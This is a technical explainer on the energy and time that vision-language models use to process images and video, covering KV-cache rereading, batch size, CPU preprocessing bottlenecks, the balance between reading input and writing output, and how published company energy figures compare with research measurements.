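Generating each token takes about 600 microseconds, and nearly 90% of that time goes to rereading the video from a 2.9-gigabyte cache. For a 3,000-token response, the chip would read the cache 3,000 times, or almost 9 trillion bytes in all, which would take 1.6 of the response's 1.8 seconds.

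By the same equation, a step takes about 84 microseconds with one 720p picture in the cache, including 10 to read the picture, and about 1,060 microseconds with the capped hour of video. Each word of the answer therefore takes almost 13 times as long to generate when the question is about the video, even though the prefill is already over. Li and colleagues address this by having the model write notes on the video and then hiding the video from it.

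These times are estimates from a model of the hardware, not measurements. F and W are the chip's rated maximum speeds, and u and v are the assumed fractions of those speeds that real software reaches. If software reached a smaller fraction of the memory speed, the video would account for even more of the step.

The batch size is the assumption that matters most. The equation leaves out the time to read the model's parameters because a large batch of requests shares that reading. For Qwen3.6-27B, the reading takes about 9,600 microseconds per step, and the table adds each request's equal share of it for several batch sizes. The listed times are each request's portion of the chip's time, so a user in a batch of 160 would wait about 160 times the listed time for each token.

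| Requests in the batch | One 720p picture | 45,000 video tokens | Share of the video's time spent reading its cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,730 microseconds | 10,240 microseconds | 5% |
| 32 | 390 microseconds | 900 microseconds | 58% |
| 160 | 145 microseconds | 660 microseconds | 80% |
| Very large | 84 microseconds | 600 microseconds | 88% |

Video barely slows text generation when a researcher runs the model alone on one chip, because the chip spends almost all its time reading the parameters. But when a company serves many users at once, adding a video makes each output token cost two to seven times as much.

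The size of the cache also limits the batch size. A B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory, and the model's parameters take up 54, which leaves room for about 42 caches of 45,000 tokens. At that batch size, each request's share of reading the parameters is about 230 microseconds per token, and reading the video takes up 63% of the step. A batch of 160 requests would need several chips working together, such as the eight-GPU server in Li and colleagues' estimate.

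## How much energy does an image or video request use on data-centre hardware?

In published measurements, answering a question about one picture uses from about 50 joules of GPU energy to more than 20,000, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for five seconds or for about forty minutes. Most of that variation comes from the size of the model and how many requests share the chip. The number of visual tokens also matters, but comparisons that hold it fixed don't show its effect. The figures below cover only the GPUs, not the rest of the data centre.

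### One picture on one chip

Moghadampanah and colleagues ran four models, each built on a language model of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on a single A100 GPU. They measured the chip's power draw every 5 milliseconds and averaged over repeated runs. Each request combined the same text prompt with an image of 512 by 512 pixels. For comparison, they gave the language model alone a text input with as many tokens as the prompt and image combined. They limited output to one token in both cases so that answer length would not affect the result.

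| Model | Tokens for the image | Energy above text of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | about 3,700 | 17% |
| InternVL3 | about 256 | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 324 | 94% |

The counts for the last three models follow from their token rules.

These percentages cover only the work specific to image requests, mainly running the vision encoder. They exclude the energy used to process the extra tokens an image adds, which is often the main effect, because the text requests used for comparison had just as many tokens. A realistic text request would contain only the typed question, about a dozen tokens rather than 3,700.

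The researchers also measured each stage separately, this time with 32-token answers. LLaVA-OneVision's encoder used 9.5 joules and prefill for its 3,715 visual tokens used 95.8, so processing the image took about 105 joules. InternVL3 used only 8.1 joules for prefill. A text-only question would use no more than that on a language model of the same size, so the image increased LLaVA-OneVision's input energy at least 13-fold. The 17% in the table is also for LLaVA-OneVision with this image.

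Ranking the models by percentage is therefore misleading. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest percentage because its encoder used 20.8 joules, six times as much as LLaVA-1.5's, while its text comparison was short and used little energy. In a separate test with 32 requests at a time, its prefill used about 7 joules per request. Adding the two gives nearly 30 joules for the image, less than a third of LLaVA-OneVision's total.

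Prefill energy follows the token count closely. LLaVA-OneVision used about 0.026 joules per visual token and InternVL3 about 0.03, so a 14-fold difference in tokens produced a 12-fold difference in energy.

The encoder uses the chip less fully than prefill does. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder added 113 milliseconds to the request at a calculated average of 184 watts, on a chip that can draw about 400. LLaVA-OneVision's prefill averaged 344 watts. Even with 32 requests at once, the chip spent long phases at 100 to 250 watts while the encoder ran on image requests, whereas it went almost straight from idle to full power on text requests. The chip uses extra energy to run at a high clock speed that the encoder can't fully use, and a lower speed would save some of that energy.

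Larger images and more images per request can both raise energy use, by an amount that depends on how each model converts images into tokens. LLaVA-1.5, which resizes every image to the same size, used nearly the same energy at every resolution, while Qwen2.5-VL's energy use rose sharply above 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each additional image in a request added about 15 to 35 joules, depending on the model. This is well below the 105 joules LLaVA-OneVision used for a single image, probably because that model stops cutting images into tiles when it receives several. In a trace modelled on real traffic, many requests had one or two images and a few had as many as 49. At 15 to 35 joules each, 49 images would use roughly 740 to 1,700 joules before the model generated any text.

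### Requests on a busy server

An operator rarely runs one request at a time, so a measurement on an otherwise empty chip says little about the cost of a commercial service. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, describe a method that comes closer. They send a server all the test requests at once and count only the period in which it handles as many together as its settings allow, which they call the steady state. They leave out the start and end of the run, when the chip is less full. Energy per request is then

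(energy in the steady state ÷ tokens generated in the steady state) × average tokens per answer

All the energy the GPUs use in that period, including energy for encoding and prefill, is thus divided among the generated tokens.

With this method, Chung and colleagues compared text, image and video requests on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models in January 2026, using the lowest-energy setting for each model and type of input. The image requests came from real users' conversations with VLMs, and the video requests from a collection of clips no longer than a few minutes. Per generated token, image requests used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy as text requests, and video requests used 1.3 to 15 times as much.

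These ratios include the effect of the extra tokens, unlike the 17 to 94%, because the text requests were chat messages of ordinary length. They also include any slowdown that pictures cause on the rest of the server. Chung and colleagues name three causes of the higher energy use: the encoder's work, the memory that visual tokens occupy, and the time the CPU needs to prepare the pictures. The last two raise energy use indirectly, by reducing the number of requests the GPU can process together.

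Long text answers take up more memory, so a GPU can handle fewer requests at once and uses more energy per token. On one B200, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model could handle 512 chat conversations at once but only 128 science problems that required long reasoning. It used 0.151 joules per token for chat and 0.312 for the science answers. A video's visual tokens limit the batch in the same way, but from the start of the answer.

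Adding a GPU can lower the energy used per token when the extra memory allows more simultaneous requests. One H100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU, had room for only 64 simultaneous requests alongside OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B. A second H100 raised the limit to 2,048 and cut the lowest energy per token by 68%, even though both chips needed power.

### When the ordinary processor holds up the GPU

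Slow image preparation limited the smallest VLM in the comparison, Qwen 3 VL 8B. The number of requests in the batch and the share of cache memory in use were both lower for images than for text, and lower still for video. If a shortage of memory had been the limit, the cache would have stayed full.

A slow CPU limits how many requests the GPU can process at once. The number of requests on a server equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one stays. As a rough calculation, if the CPU prepares ten images a second and each answer takes five seconds, about 50 requests are on the GPU at any moment, even if its memory could hold more. If the CPU prepares one video a second and answers take just as long, there are about five. The GPU keeps drawing power in both cases, so each token accounts for a much larger share of that power in the batch of five.

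A faster GPU sits idle for longer, because it finishes each image sooner and then waits for the CPU to prepare the next one. Idle time is greatest with small models, which also finish quickly, while a large model keeps the GPU busy as the CPU works. This probably explains why some image requests in the study used only 1.1 times as much energy as text requests.

*Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that CPU work often accounts for most of the delay in small VLMs, because programmers have already optimized the GPU work so thoroughly. A series of fixes, mostly to the CPU work, cut InternVL3-2B's time to first token from 124 milliseconds to 58.

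Video takes more preparation than images because the server must decompress the file before it can pick out frames. GPUs have special circuits for this, but *Enabling Disaggregated Multi-Stage MLLM Inference via GPU-Internal Scheduling and Resource Sharing* (2025) reports that the leading serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, decompress video on the CPU by default. One reason to accept this default is that decompression on the GPU competes with the model for the chip. The paper's solution is to split each video among the decompression circuits of several GPUs, which shortens the wait.

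Better software can ease the bottleneck, as Xiaomi's did. The upper ends of the ranges, 5.2 and 15, therefore partly reflect the server software and CPUs of late 2025, and may not apply to a server that handles preparation better.

### Why larger batches use less energy per token

A GPU draws some power, called static power, no matter how little work it does. Static power and the time the chip spends reading the model's parameters at each decoding step do not change with batch size, so each token's share of both shrinks as the batch grows.

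For Qwen3.6-27B with one picture in the cache, the estimated chip time per token fell from 9,730 microseconds for a single request to 390 microseconds in a batch of 32. Energy per token falls somewhat less than time, because a busier chip draws more power.

Chung and colleagues measured a three- to fivefold drop in energy per token as they enlarged the batch. The gain shrinks once the chip is fully occupied, which happened at around 512 requests for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. For DeepSeek R1, a much larger model spread over eight B200s, energy per token was still falling at the largest batch that fitted in memory. Larger batches also make answers slower, because each step takes longer.

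These curves cover only text models. The researchers left VLMs out of that part of the study because CPU delays made it hard to separate the causes. Two later studies help fill this gap.

Palladino, Palermo and colleagues (2026), in *EnergyLens*, found a similar curve for text requests to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on A100s, with energy per request dropping steeply at first and levelling off at about 5 to 10 joules before the batch size reached 50. They add that the prefill of visual tokens does not benefit in the same way, because each request has its own image and none of that work can be shared. Likewise, in the measurements on the single A100, processing 32 requests together cut InternVL3's prefill energy only from 8.1 to 6.1 joules per request.

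The clearest evidence for VLMs comes from Sun and colleagues, who ran Qwen3-VL-8B in November 2026 on three L40S chips, a cheaper kind of data-centre GPU, using requests from the same collection of real image conversations. Each chip processed its requests in full, from encoding to the last token.

| Requests per second | Power of the three GPUs | Energy per request | Average time to first token |
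|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 789 watts | about 197 joules | 0.13 seconds |
| 20 | 945 watts | about 47 joules | 0.20 seconds |

The energy column is power divided by the request rate. Five times as many requests raised power by only 20%, so each request used less than a quarter as much energy. The chips already registered as busy about 100% of the time at the lower rate, but that reading only records whether something is running, so a chip writing a handful of answers counts as busy even when most of its circuits are idle.

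Energy per request also depends on the model, even at the same load. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL at up to 20 requests a second, but went no higher than 5 with InternVL3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano VL, which both cut images into tiles. Nemotron used about 300 joules per request at two requests a second, calculated from the encoder chip's share of the total. That figure reflects both the light load and the heavier work per image.

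### How the two sets of figures fit together

The A100 study measures the joules used to read a picture, while the Qwen 3 study divides a server's total energy by the number of tokens it generates. Converting between the two requires the length of the answer. For text, *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that a longer answer uses more energy in total but less per generated token, because the fixed energy used to read the input is spread over more tokens.

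The effect on image requests is large. The table assumes that writing takes 0.15 joules per token, as in the chat test of the 32-billion-parameter model, and that reading an image takes either 30 joules, as with Qwen2.5-VL, or 105 joules, as with LLaVA-OneVision. These figures come from different chips and models, so the table illustrates the pattern and is not a forecast.

| | Answer of 100 tokens | Answer of 600 tokens |
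|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15 joules | 90 joules |
| With a 30-joule picture | 45 joules (3 times) | 120 joules (1.3 times) |
| With a 105-joule picture | 120 joules (8 times) | 195 joules (2.2 times) |

Even without a slow CPU, the ratio ranges from 1.3 to 8, roughly the spread that Chung and colleagues measured for images. The two studies therefore don't conflict. The same model could even show both an 18% overhead over text of equal length and a fivefold increase per generated token, if its answers were short or its CPU slow.

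The ratio for images therefore also tends to rise as a server gets busier. Large batches greatly reduce the energy used for writing output but do less for reading input, so the image's share of the energy grows while the total per request falls. An operator who looked only at the ratio could mistake an efficient server for a wasteful one.

### Larger models

Both studies worked mainly with small and medium-sized models. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Tokens*, Jalli, Korati Prasanna and Choudhury (2026) measured bigger ones at Ericsson, the telephone-network equipment maker. They gave the models records of mobile-phone masts, either as numbers or as a chart, and had them look for faults. They ran one request at a time, and every answer was 256 tokens long.

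| Model | Chips | Energy with the chart | Energy with the numbers as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | one RTX A6000 | 3,151 joules | 7,768 joules |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | two A100s | 2,397 joules | 4,363 joules |
| Llama-3.2-90B | four A100s | 23,557 joules | 59,751 joules |

The picture took fewer tokens than the numbers in every case. Eight series of measurements over about four days took 46,000 to 60,000 text tokens as numbers but only 5,400 to 16,800 visual tokens as a chart. The text counts would have been higher if the researchers had not cut the numbers off at 32,000 to 40,000 tokens. Llama, before any extra training, also detected faults better from the chart, scoring 0.36 against 0.19 from the numbers on a measure that combines missed faults with false alarms. Whether a picture adds to energy use depends on what the user would otherwise have sent.

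The absolute figures are far higher than those for a busy server, only partly because the models are large. Two A100s running Qwen2.5-VL-72B drew 182 watts together, and two idle A100s draw about 160, so static power accounted for most of the 2,397 joules. The total works out to more than 9 joules for each of the 256 tokens, about 60 times the figure for the 32-billion-parameter model in chat on a fully loaded B200.

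Results from such set-ups also vary a good deal. In another of the Ericsson team's experiments, the same 72-billion-parameter model used 6,660 joules on a chart with a similar number of tokens. When the researchers drew the chart at twice the resolution, the image went from 5,112 visual tokens to 17,303 and the energy rose to 8,818 joules, an increase of about 0.18 joules for each extra token. LLaVA-OneVision, which has a tenth of the parameters, used 0.026 joules per extra token. The energy needed to read a token thus grows with the size of the model, though a little less than proportionally.

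*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study published by Microsoft, estimates that figures based on conditions unlike those of a commercial service overstate the energy of a text query by 4 to 20 times. The Ericsson figures have the same problem when applied to a large chat service, but they are realistic for a company that runs one request at a time on its own chips.

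Red Hat, a software company, tested a still larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, on a server with eight B200 chips for MLPerf, an industry benchmark. With all the requests available at the start, the server completed 79 a second. A B200 can draw up to 1,000 watts, so the chips used at most about 100 joules per request. The true figure is probably lower, because chips seldom run at their rated power. Chung, Liu and colleagues found that estimates based on rated power were up to 4.1 times too high.

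A model with 235 billion parameters on a full server can use less energy per picture than the 197 joules an 8-billion-parameter model used on a lightly loaded one. This is partly because Qwen3-VL-235B uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for any given token. The two tests also used different requests and chips, but the difference in energy use between a full server and a lightly loaded one is large enough to outweigh a big difference in model size.

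### Video

Absolute figures for video are scarcer. Palladino and colleagues compared text, images and video on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model and found that video with a question used several times as much energy as text, no matter how they divided the model among A100s. The gap narrowed when they used more chips. The 15-fold ratio for Qwen 3 comes from short clips, so we can infer little from it about an hour-long recording.

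Agarwal and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 176 seconds on an H200 to encode an hour of video and fill the cache. An H200 can draw up to 700 watts, so the two stages used at most about 123,000 joules, or 34 watt-hours. They probably used much less, given how little power the A100 drew while encoding images.

At 0.026 joules per token, prefill for the roughly 200,000 visual tokens in an hour of video would take about 5,000 joules, or 1.4 watt-hours. That equals the energy of about 100 single-image requests on the busy L40S server. It is a lower limit because it leaves out the encoder, the faster growth of attention computation in long sequences, and the energy used to generate the answer.

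## Which uses more energy, reading the image or writing the answer?

A VLM reads an image by running the vision encoder and then prefill, and it writes the answer by decoding. In 2026, three research groups measured how energy use divides between reading and writing on small devices and reached different conclusions. In July, Zhan and colleagues concluded that writing takes nearly all of the energy, so shortening answers saves far more than shrinking images. In November, Duan, Wang and colleagues replied in *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* that reading takes nearly all of it when a camera keeps feeding pictures to the model. Most of the disagreement comes from how many visual and output tokens each group assumed.

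### The case that writing dominates

Zhan and colleagues ran five open-weight VLMs with 1 to 4 billion parameters on a gaming laptop with an NVIDIA RTX 3070 GPU and on a Jetson Orin NX, a small NVIDIA board for robots, in its 15-watt mode. The models handled one request at a time, either describing a photograph or naming its main object in one word.

For a given model and device, average power varied by less than 5%, whatever the image or the question. Qwen2.5-VL-3B drew about 77 watts on the laptop whether the image produced 73 visual tokens or 1,033. On the Jetson, it drew 14.1 watts while describing pictures and 14.4 while giving one-word answers. The proposed explanation is that prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, decoding keeps the memory busy, and both draw about the same power on these chips. If so, the stage that takes longer uses more energy, because energy is power multiplied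 by time.

They then fitted the time for a request to a simple formula:

time = a × input tokens + b × output tokens + fixed overhead

On the laptop, each output token took 11 to 39 times as long as an input token, because the model rereads its parameters for every token it generates. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an input token took 0.67 milliseconds and an output token took 8.18, or 12 times as long. With images of 448 by 448 pixels, generating the answer (decoding) accounted for 86 to 97% of the energy.

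Crowded photographs used more energy than simple ones for the same reason. InternVL3-1B used between 104 and 428 joules on images of the same size. Reading each image took the same time, but the model wrote longer descriptions when there was more to describe.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the laptop's power readings cover the whole machine or only the GPU, so the readings are more useful as ratios than as absolute amounts.

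### The same tests with larger images and shorter answers

The total energy for each stage depends on the number of tokens as well as the ratio per token, and a request can have far more input tokens than output tokens. At 12 to 1, reading the 1,033 visual tokens of an 896-pixel image takes as long as writing 85 tokens. The table uses the laptop timings for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to estimate the share of time, and so roughly of energy, that goes to writing in other cases. It leaves out the fixed overhead of 143 milliseconds per request.

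| Answer length | 448 × 448 image (265 tokens) | 896 × 896 image (1,033 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens | 92% | 75% |
| 100 tokens | 82% | 54% |
| 3 tokens | 12% | 3% |

Only the first cell falls within the range of 86 to 97%.

Measurements on the Jetson show the same effect directly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B described photographs at four sizes, and its answers averaged between 102 and 146 tokens.

| Image (pixels) | Visual tokens | Reading | Writing | Writing's share |
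|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 73 | 23 joules | 338 joules | 94% |
| 448 × 448 | 265 | 89 joules | 234 joules | 72% |
| 672 × 672 | 585 | 223 joules | 249 joules | 53% |
| 896 × 896 | 1,033 | 265 joules | 223 joules | 46% |

At the largest size, an output token still used about eight times as much energy as a visual token (2.0 joules against 0.26), but the model read 1,033 visual tokens and wrote only about 109.

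InternVL3-1B converts every image to the same number of tokens, and its writing share stayed between 87 and 91% at all four image sizes. Shortening the answer had a much larger effect. When Zhan and colleagues asked for one word instead of a description, the model's average output fell from 398 tokens to 3, its energy use fell from 291 joules to 28, and writing took only 4% of the time.

The paper's appendix puts reading at 5 to 30% of the energy used on the Jetson, and uses that range to calculate the most energy that discarding visual tokens could save. But reading's measured share was 47% at 672 pixels and 54% at 896, so the calculated limit is too low for large images. The finding that writing uses more energy than reading holds for descriptions of a hundred tokens or more when the image produces only a few hundred visual tokens.

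Duan and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on a Jetson AGX Thor, a much more powerful board. Each model again drew nearly constant power, and its energy use rose linearly with answer length. But decoding took a smaller share of the energy, 53 to 82% for descriptions of 82 to 331 tokens. They attribute the difference mainly to their wider choice of vision encoders, some of which use a lot of energy, and to storing the models' parameters in 4 bits, which reduces the energy used by each decoding step.

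### An equation for one request

In *Seeing at the Edge*, Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2-VL-2B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, with a Hailo-10H AI chip attached, and on a Jetson Orin Nano Super. They used a meter on the power supply to measure the whole board, including its memory and fan, rather than only the processor. On the Jetson, the built-in sensor read only about 76% of the power the meter recorded. Zhan and colleagues used the same kind of sensor on their Jetson, so their absolute figures for that board are probably too low. The split between reading and writing would change little if the sensor misses a similar fraction in both stages.

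To separate the two stages, Liao and colleagues kept one image and one question and forced the model to write exactly 1, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 tokens, three times each. They did this at three image sizes and also without the image. The results lie close to a straight line:

energy = base + image + (energy per output token × number of output tokens)

- *Base* is the fixed energy of a request without an image, including the work of processing the typed question.
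- *Image* is the extra fixed energy when the request includes an image of a given size.
- *Energy per output token* is the slope of the line, measured with the image present.

For an image 1,120 pixels on its longer side, about 1,200 visual tokens, the Jetson's values are 0.70 joules, 5.90 joules and 0.583 joules per token. An answer of 3 tokens therefore takes

0.70 + 5.90 + 3 × 0.583 = 8.35 joules

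and the image's fixed energy makes up 71% of it. An answer of 120 tokens, about the average in their tests, takes

0.70 + 5.90 + 120 × 0.583 = 76.6 joules

and the image's share drops to 8%. The table adds the Raspberry Pi, whose values at this image size are 8.49 joules, 4.92 joules and 0.404 joules per token.

| Device and answer | Base | Image | Writing | Total | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
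| Jetson, 3 tokens | 0.70 J | 5.90 J | 1.7 J | 8.35 J | 71% |
| Jetson, 120 tokens | 0.70 J | 5.90 J | 70.0 J | 76.6 J | 8% |
| Raspberry Pi, 3 tokens | 8.49 J | 4.92 J | 1.2 J | 14.6 J | 34% |
| Raspberry Pi, 120 tokens | 8.49 J | 4.92 J | 48.5 J | 61.9 J | 8% |

For a very short answer on the Pi, the base is the largest part of the total. Shrinking the picture would save little there.

Dividing the image's energy by the energy per output token gives the length at which an answer uses as much energy as the image. On the Jetson, this is about 2 tokens for a 448-pixel image, 4 for 672 pixels and 10 for 1,120. On the Pi, it is 2, 5 and 12. Any answer longer than a short sentence therefore uses more energy than the image, which supports Zhan and colleagues.

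The equation has some error for very short answers. On the Jetson, single-token requests used 0.22 to 0.26 joules more than it predicts, or up to 12% more for the smallest image. The constants also come from one small model, tested with one image and question on one unit of each board.

The image also increases the energy used to write the answer. The Jetson used 0.549 joules per output token without an image and 0.583 with the 1,120-pixel image in the KV cache. Over 120 tokens, that difference adds 4 joules, bringing the image's total to 9.9 joules, or 13% of the request's energy use.

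### Why the cost of reading varies so much

The two groups' Jetson boards each drew about 14 watts but took very different times to read an image. In Zhan and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B took 6.3 seconds to read a 448-pixel image, which is 265 visual tokens. In Liao and colleagues' test, Qwen2-VL-2B took about 0.74 seconds to read an average of 1,204 visual tokens. Writing was also faster on Liao and colleagues' board, but only by a factor of four.

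Experiments by Duan and colleagues show how differences of this size can arise. In their measurements, the energy per output token rises steadily with model size, while the energy for reading an image does not. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two.

| Model on the Jetson Thor | Reading one image | Writing one token | Answer length that uses as much energy as the image |
|---|---|---|---|
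| Qwen2-VL-2B | 14.6 J | 0.51 J | 29 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.5 J | 1.02 J | 25 tokens |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.9 J | 1.31 J | 67 tokens |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.7 J | 2.22 J | 15 tokens |
| InternVL3-8B | 64.6 J | 2.19 J | 29 tokens |
| Gemma-3-12B | 118.5 J | 3.22 J | 37 tokens |

These energy figures for reading the image include the base energy of a request, which Liao and colleagues count separately. For requests too short to measure, the researchers used the model's average power to estimate the energy.

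Gemma-3-4B used more energy to read an image than InternVL3-8B, a model twice its size, even though Gemma's input was 281 tokens long and InternVL3's was 941. Duan and colleagues conclude that the speed of the encoder matters more than the number of tokens. Gemma's design probably explains much of this, because its encoder processes 4,096 patches even for a small photograph, and the final token count doesn't reflect most of that work.

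The software used to run a model can also change the balance. With llama.cpp, which is popular for running models on small computers, Qwen2.5-VL-3B used 25.5 joules to read an image and 1.02 joules to write a token, so writing 25 tokens took as much energy as reading the image. With vLLM, which is more common on servers, it used 8.1 joules per image and 2.08 per token, so about 4 tokens matched the image. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of software, because the llama.cpp version stored its parameters in 4 bits and the vLLM version in 16.

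The researchers also ran Gemma-3-4B's encoder on the CPU instead of the GPU. Reading one image then took 57 seconds instead of 1.5 and used about 2,370 joules instead of 88. The same problem could explain the slow reading on the first group's Jetson, but this is a guess. That board also ran a larger model in a low-power mode, which would explain part of the gap.

### Many images and short answers

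A robot or security camera may look at many frames before it writes anything. Duan and colleagues describe this case with a variant of the energy equation:

energy = frames × energy to read one frame + output tokens × energy per output token

For ten frames, or one second of video at ten frames a second, and a ten-token command, reading would use 92 to 97% of the energy for every model. With Qwen3-VL-8B, reading would take 337 joules and writing 22. The researchers calculated these figures from their single-image measurements and did not run a camera. A real system could use less energy on reading by reusing tokens from frames that barely change. Writing a longer answer of 200 tokens uses as much energy as reading three frames with Gemma-3-4B or eight with Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

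Results for text models are similar. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that prefill used a negligible share of the energy for answers of 256 tokens, even when the input grew to 2,048 tokens. In *Towards Green AI* (2026), which studied software-development tasks, prefill used much less energy than decoding except when the input was 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long and the output was at most 10. Few people type prompts that long, but a single phone photograph can produce as many tokens, so asking for the total on a photographed receipt can easily meet both conditions.

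### Data-centre servers

Data-centre GPUs do not draw near-constant power. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) measured the energy a text model, Llama 3.1-8B, used to reply to "thank you" on an H100 handling one request at a time. The chip drew 684 watts during prefill and 293 during decoding. According to the paper's fitted formulas, an output token took 82 times as long as an input token but used only 35 times as much energy. Estimating energy from time alone would therefore understate the energy of reading relative to writing by more than half. Image encoding complicates the comparison further, since the A100 that Moghadampanah and colleagues tested drew well below full power during that stage.

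Larger batches save energy mainly in decoding, so they further increase reading's share of the total. On the same 8-billion-parameter text model, *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) found that larger batches did not reduce prefill's energy per processed token. The small-device studies all ran one request at a time, which is when writing uses the most energy, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to busy servers.

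A rough calculation suggests that reading the image often uses less energy than writing the answer. Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per output token for a 32-billion-parameter text model in chat, where the average reply was 627 tokens. At that rate, the energy LLaVA-OneVision used to read one image on the A100 would be enough to write about 700 tokens, slightly more than a whole reply. The energy Qwen2.5-VL used would be enough for about 200 tokens, and the energy InternVL3 used, in batches of 32, for about 50. These figures come from different chips and models, so they show only the order of magnitude.

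When a model reasons at length, however, writing the answer uses more energy than reading the image. The same text model wrote an average of 7,035 tokens for each hard science problem and used 2,192 joules. Even LLaVA-OneVision's image reading, at about 105 joules, would be less than 5% of the energy for such a request.

### Long video

In Agarwal and colleagues' test with an hour of video, reading the video (encoding it and filling the cache) took 99% of the time when the model answered one question. When it answered 100 questions about the same stored video, reading still took 55% of the time.

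A model that reasons at length about a video spends much more time writing, but Li and colleagues estimated that most of that time goes to rereading the video. When they had the software hide the video after the first 512 output tokens, Qwen3.6-27B's responses on lecture videos stayed about as long (3,343 tokens on average, compared with 3,425), but the estimated decoding time fell by 74%. Measurements that only separate prefill from decoding would include all of that time under writing, although most of it depends on the length of the video. The estimate covers the chip's time in large batches. It can't be converted to joules without the chip's power during these steps, which the researchers did not measure.

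The table shows which stage takes more energy or time in each use. "Measured" means researchers timed or metered the whole case, and "calculated" means the figure combines separate measurements.

| Use | Larger part | Share or comparison | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answer about one image, small device | Reading | 96% of time | Measured (Zhan and colleagues) |
| Description of 82 to 331 tokens, small device | Writing | 53 to 82% of energy | Measured (Duan and colleagues) |
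| Description of about 109 tokens, 896-pixel image, token count grows with size | Reading, narrowly | 54% of energy | Measured (Zhan and colleagues) |
| Answer of 120 tokens, 1,120-pixel image, Jetson | Writing | 91% of energy | Calculated from a line fitted to measurements (Liao and colleagues) |
| Ten camera frames, then a ten-token command | Reading | 92 to 97% of energy | Calculated (Duan and colleagues) |
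| Chat about one picture, busy server | Depends on the model | Image equals about 50 to 700 output tokens | Calculated from different chips and models |
| Thousands of reasoning tokens about one picture, busy server | Writing | More than 95% of energy | Calculated from different chips and models |
| One short question about an hour of video | Reading | 99% of time | Measured (Agarwal and colleagues) |
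| Thousands of reasoning tokens about a long video | Rereading the video while writing | Nearly 90% of each decoding step's time | Modelled (Li and colleagues) |

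## How do these measurements compare with the figures AI companies publish?

AI companies have published few energy figures, and those figures describe text requests. Google reports that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. That falls within the range researchers have measured for questions about one picture, but Google counted the energy used across a whole data centre, while the researchers counted only the energy used by GPUs. What an energy figure includes is called its *measurement boundary*, and a wider boundary can more than double the result.

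### What an energy figure can include

The narrowest measurements cover only the AI chip. Server-level measurements add the CPU and its memory. A public service also uses power to keep idle servers ready for busy periods.

Figures measured at the data-centre boundary also include the energy used for cooling and power conversion. Operators express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole site divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. Google's data centres average a PUE of 1.09, so cooling and other overheads add 9% to the energy used by the computing equipment.

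None of these figures count the network that carries the request or the manufacture of the hardware. Hardware is made once, so analysts spread the footprint of making it over all the requests it will handle. They usually measure that footprint in grams of carbon dioxide, not joules.

Differences in measurement boundary and test conditions can produce very different figures for the same model. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two published results for the text model Llama 3.1 70B, which work out at about 0.28 and 1.7 watt-hours per prompt, a sixfold difference. For this reason, *TokWatt* (2026), an open database of AI energy figures, labels each entry with its boundary.

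A sensor can also miss part of the power it is supposed to measure. The Jetson's built-in sensor sits on the computing module, so it misses the fan, the board the module plugs into and the losses in the voltage regulators. It reported about 76% of the power the board drew, which means a reading of 10 joules corresponded to about 13 joules from the power supply. The ratio varied by only about 1% between prompts, so an owner of the same board could correct for it. The correction would not carry over to other boards, since Liao and colleagues cite earlier work in which such sensors missed up to about half of the power.

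According to *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026), NVIDIA's GB10, the chip in its DGX Spark desktop computer, can't show how much energy each program uses. A developer who runs an AI agent on it therefore can't directly measure the energy used by the software that coordinates the agent's steps.

### Google's figure for a text prompt

Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured power at the power supplies of the machines that run Gemini. They added up the energy over at least a day, multiplied it by the PUE and divided by the number of prompts. The energy total includes the model that writes the answer and the smaller models that route and rank prompts. The table gives the result for May 2025.

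| Part of the service | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| CPU and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle spare machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | |

For comparison with laboratory tests, a second estimate covered only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. It came to 0.10 watt-hours, less than half the full figure.

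Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per median prompt excludes training, the user's phone or computer, and the network outside Google's data centres. Vahdat and Dean (2025) acknowledge in a footnote to *How much energy does Google's AI use?* that nobody outside Google has verified it. The figure is also out of date, probably by a wide margin, because Google reports that the energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year before the measurement.

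Google's published median is the average energy per prompt for one of its models. Google ranked its models by that average and chose the one that handled the prompt in the middle of the ranking. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much more energy a long or difficult prompt uses.

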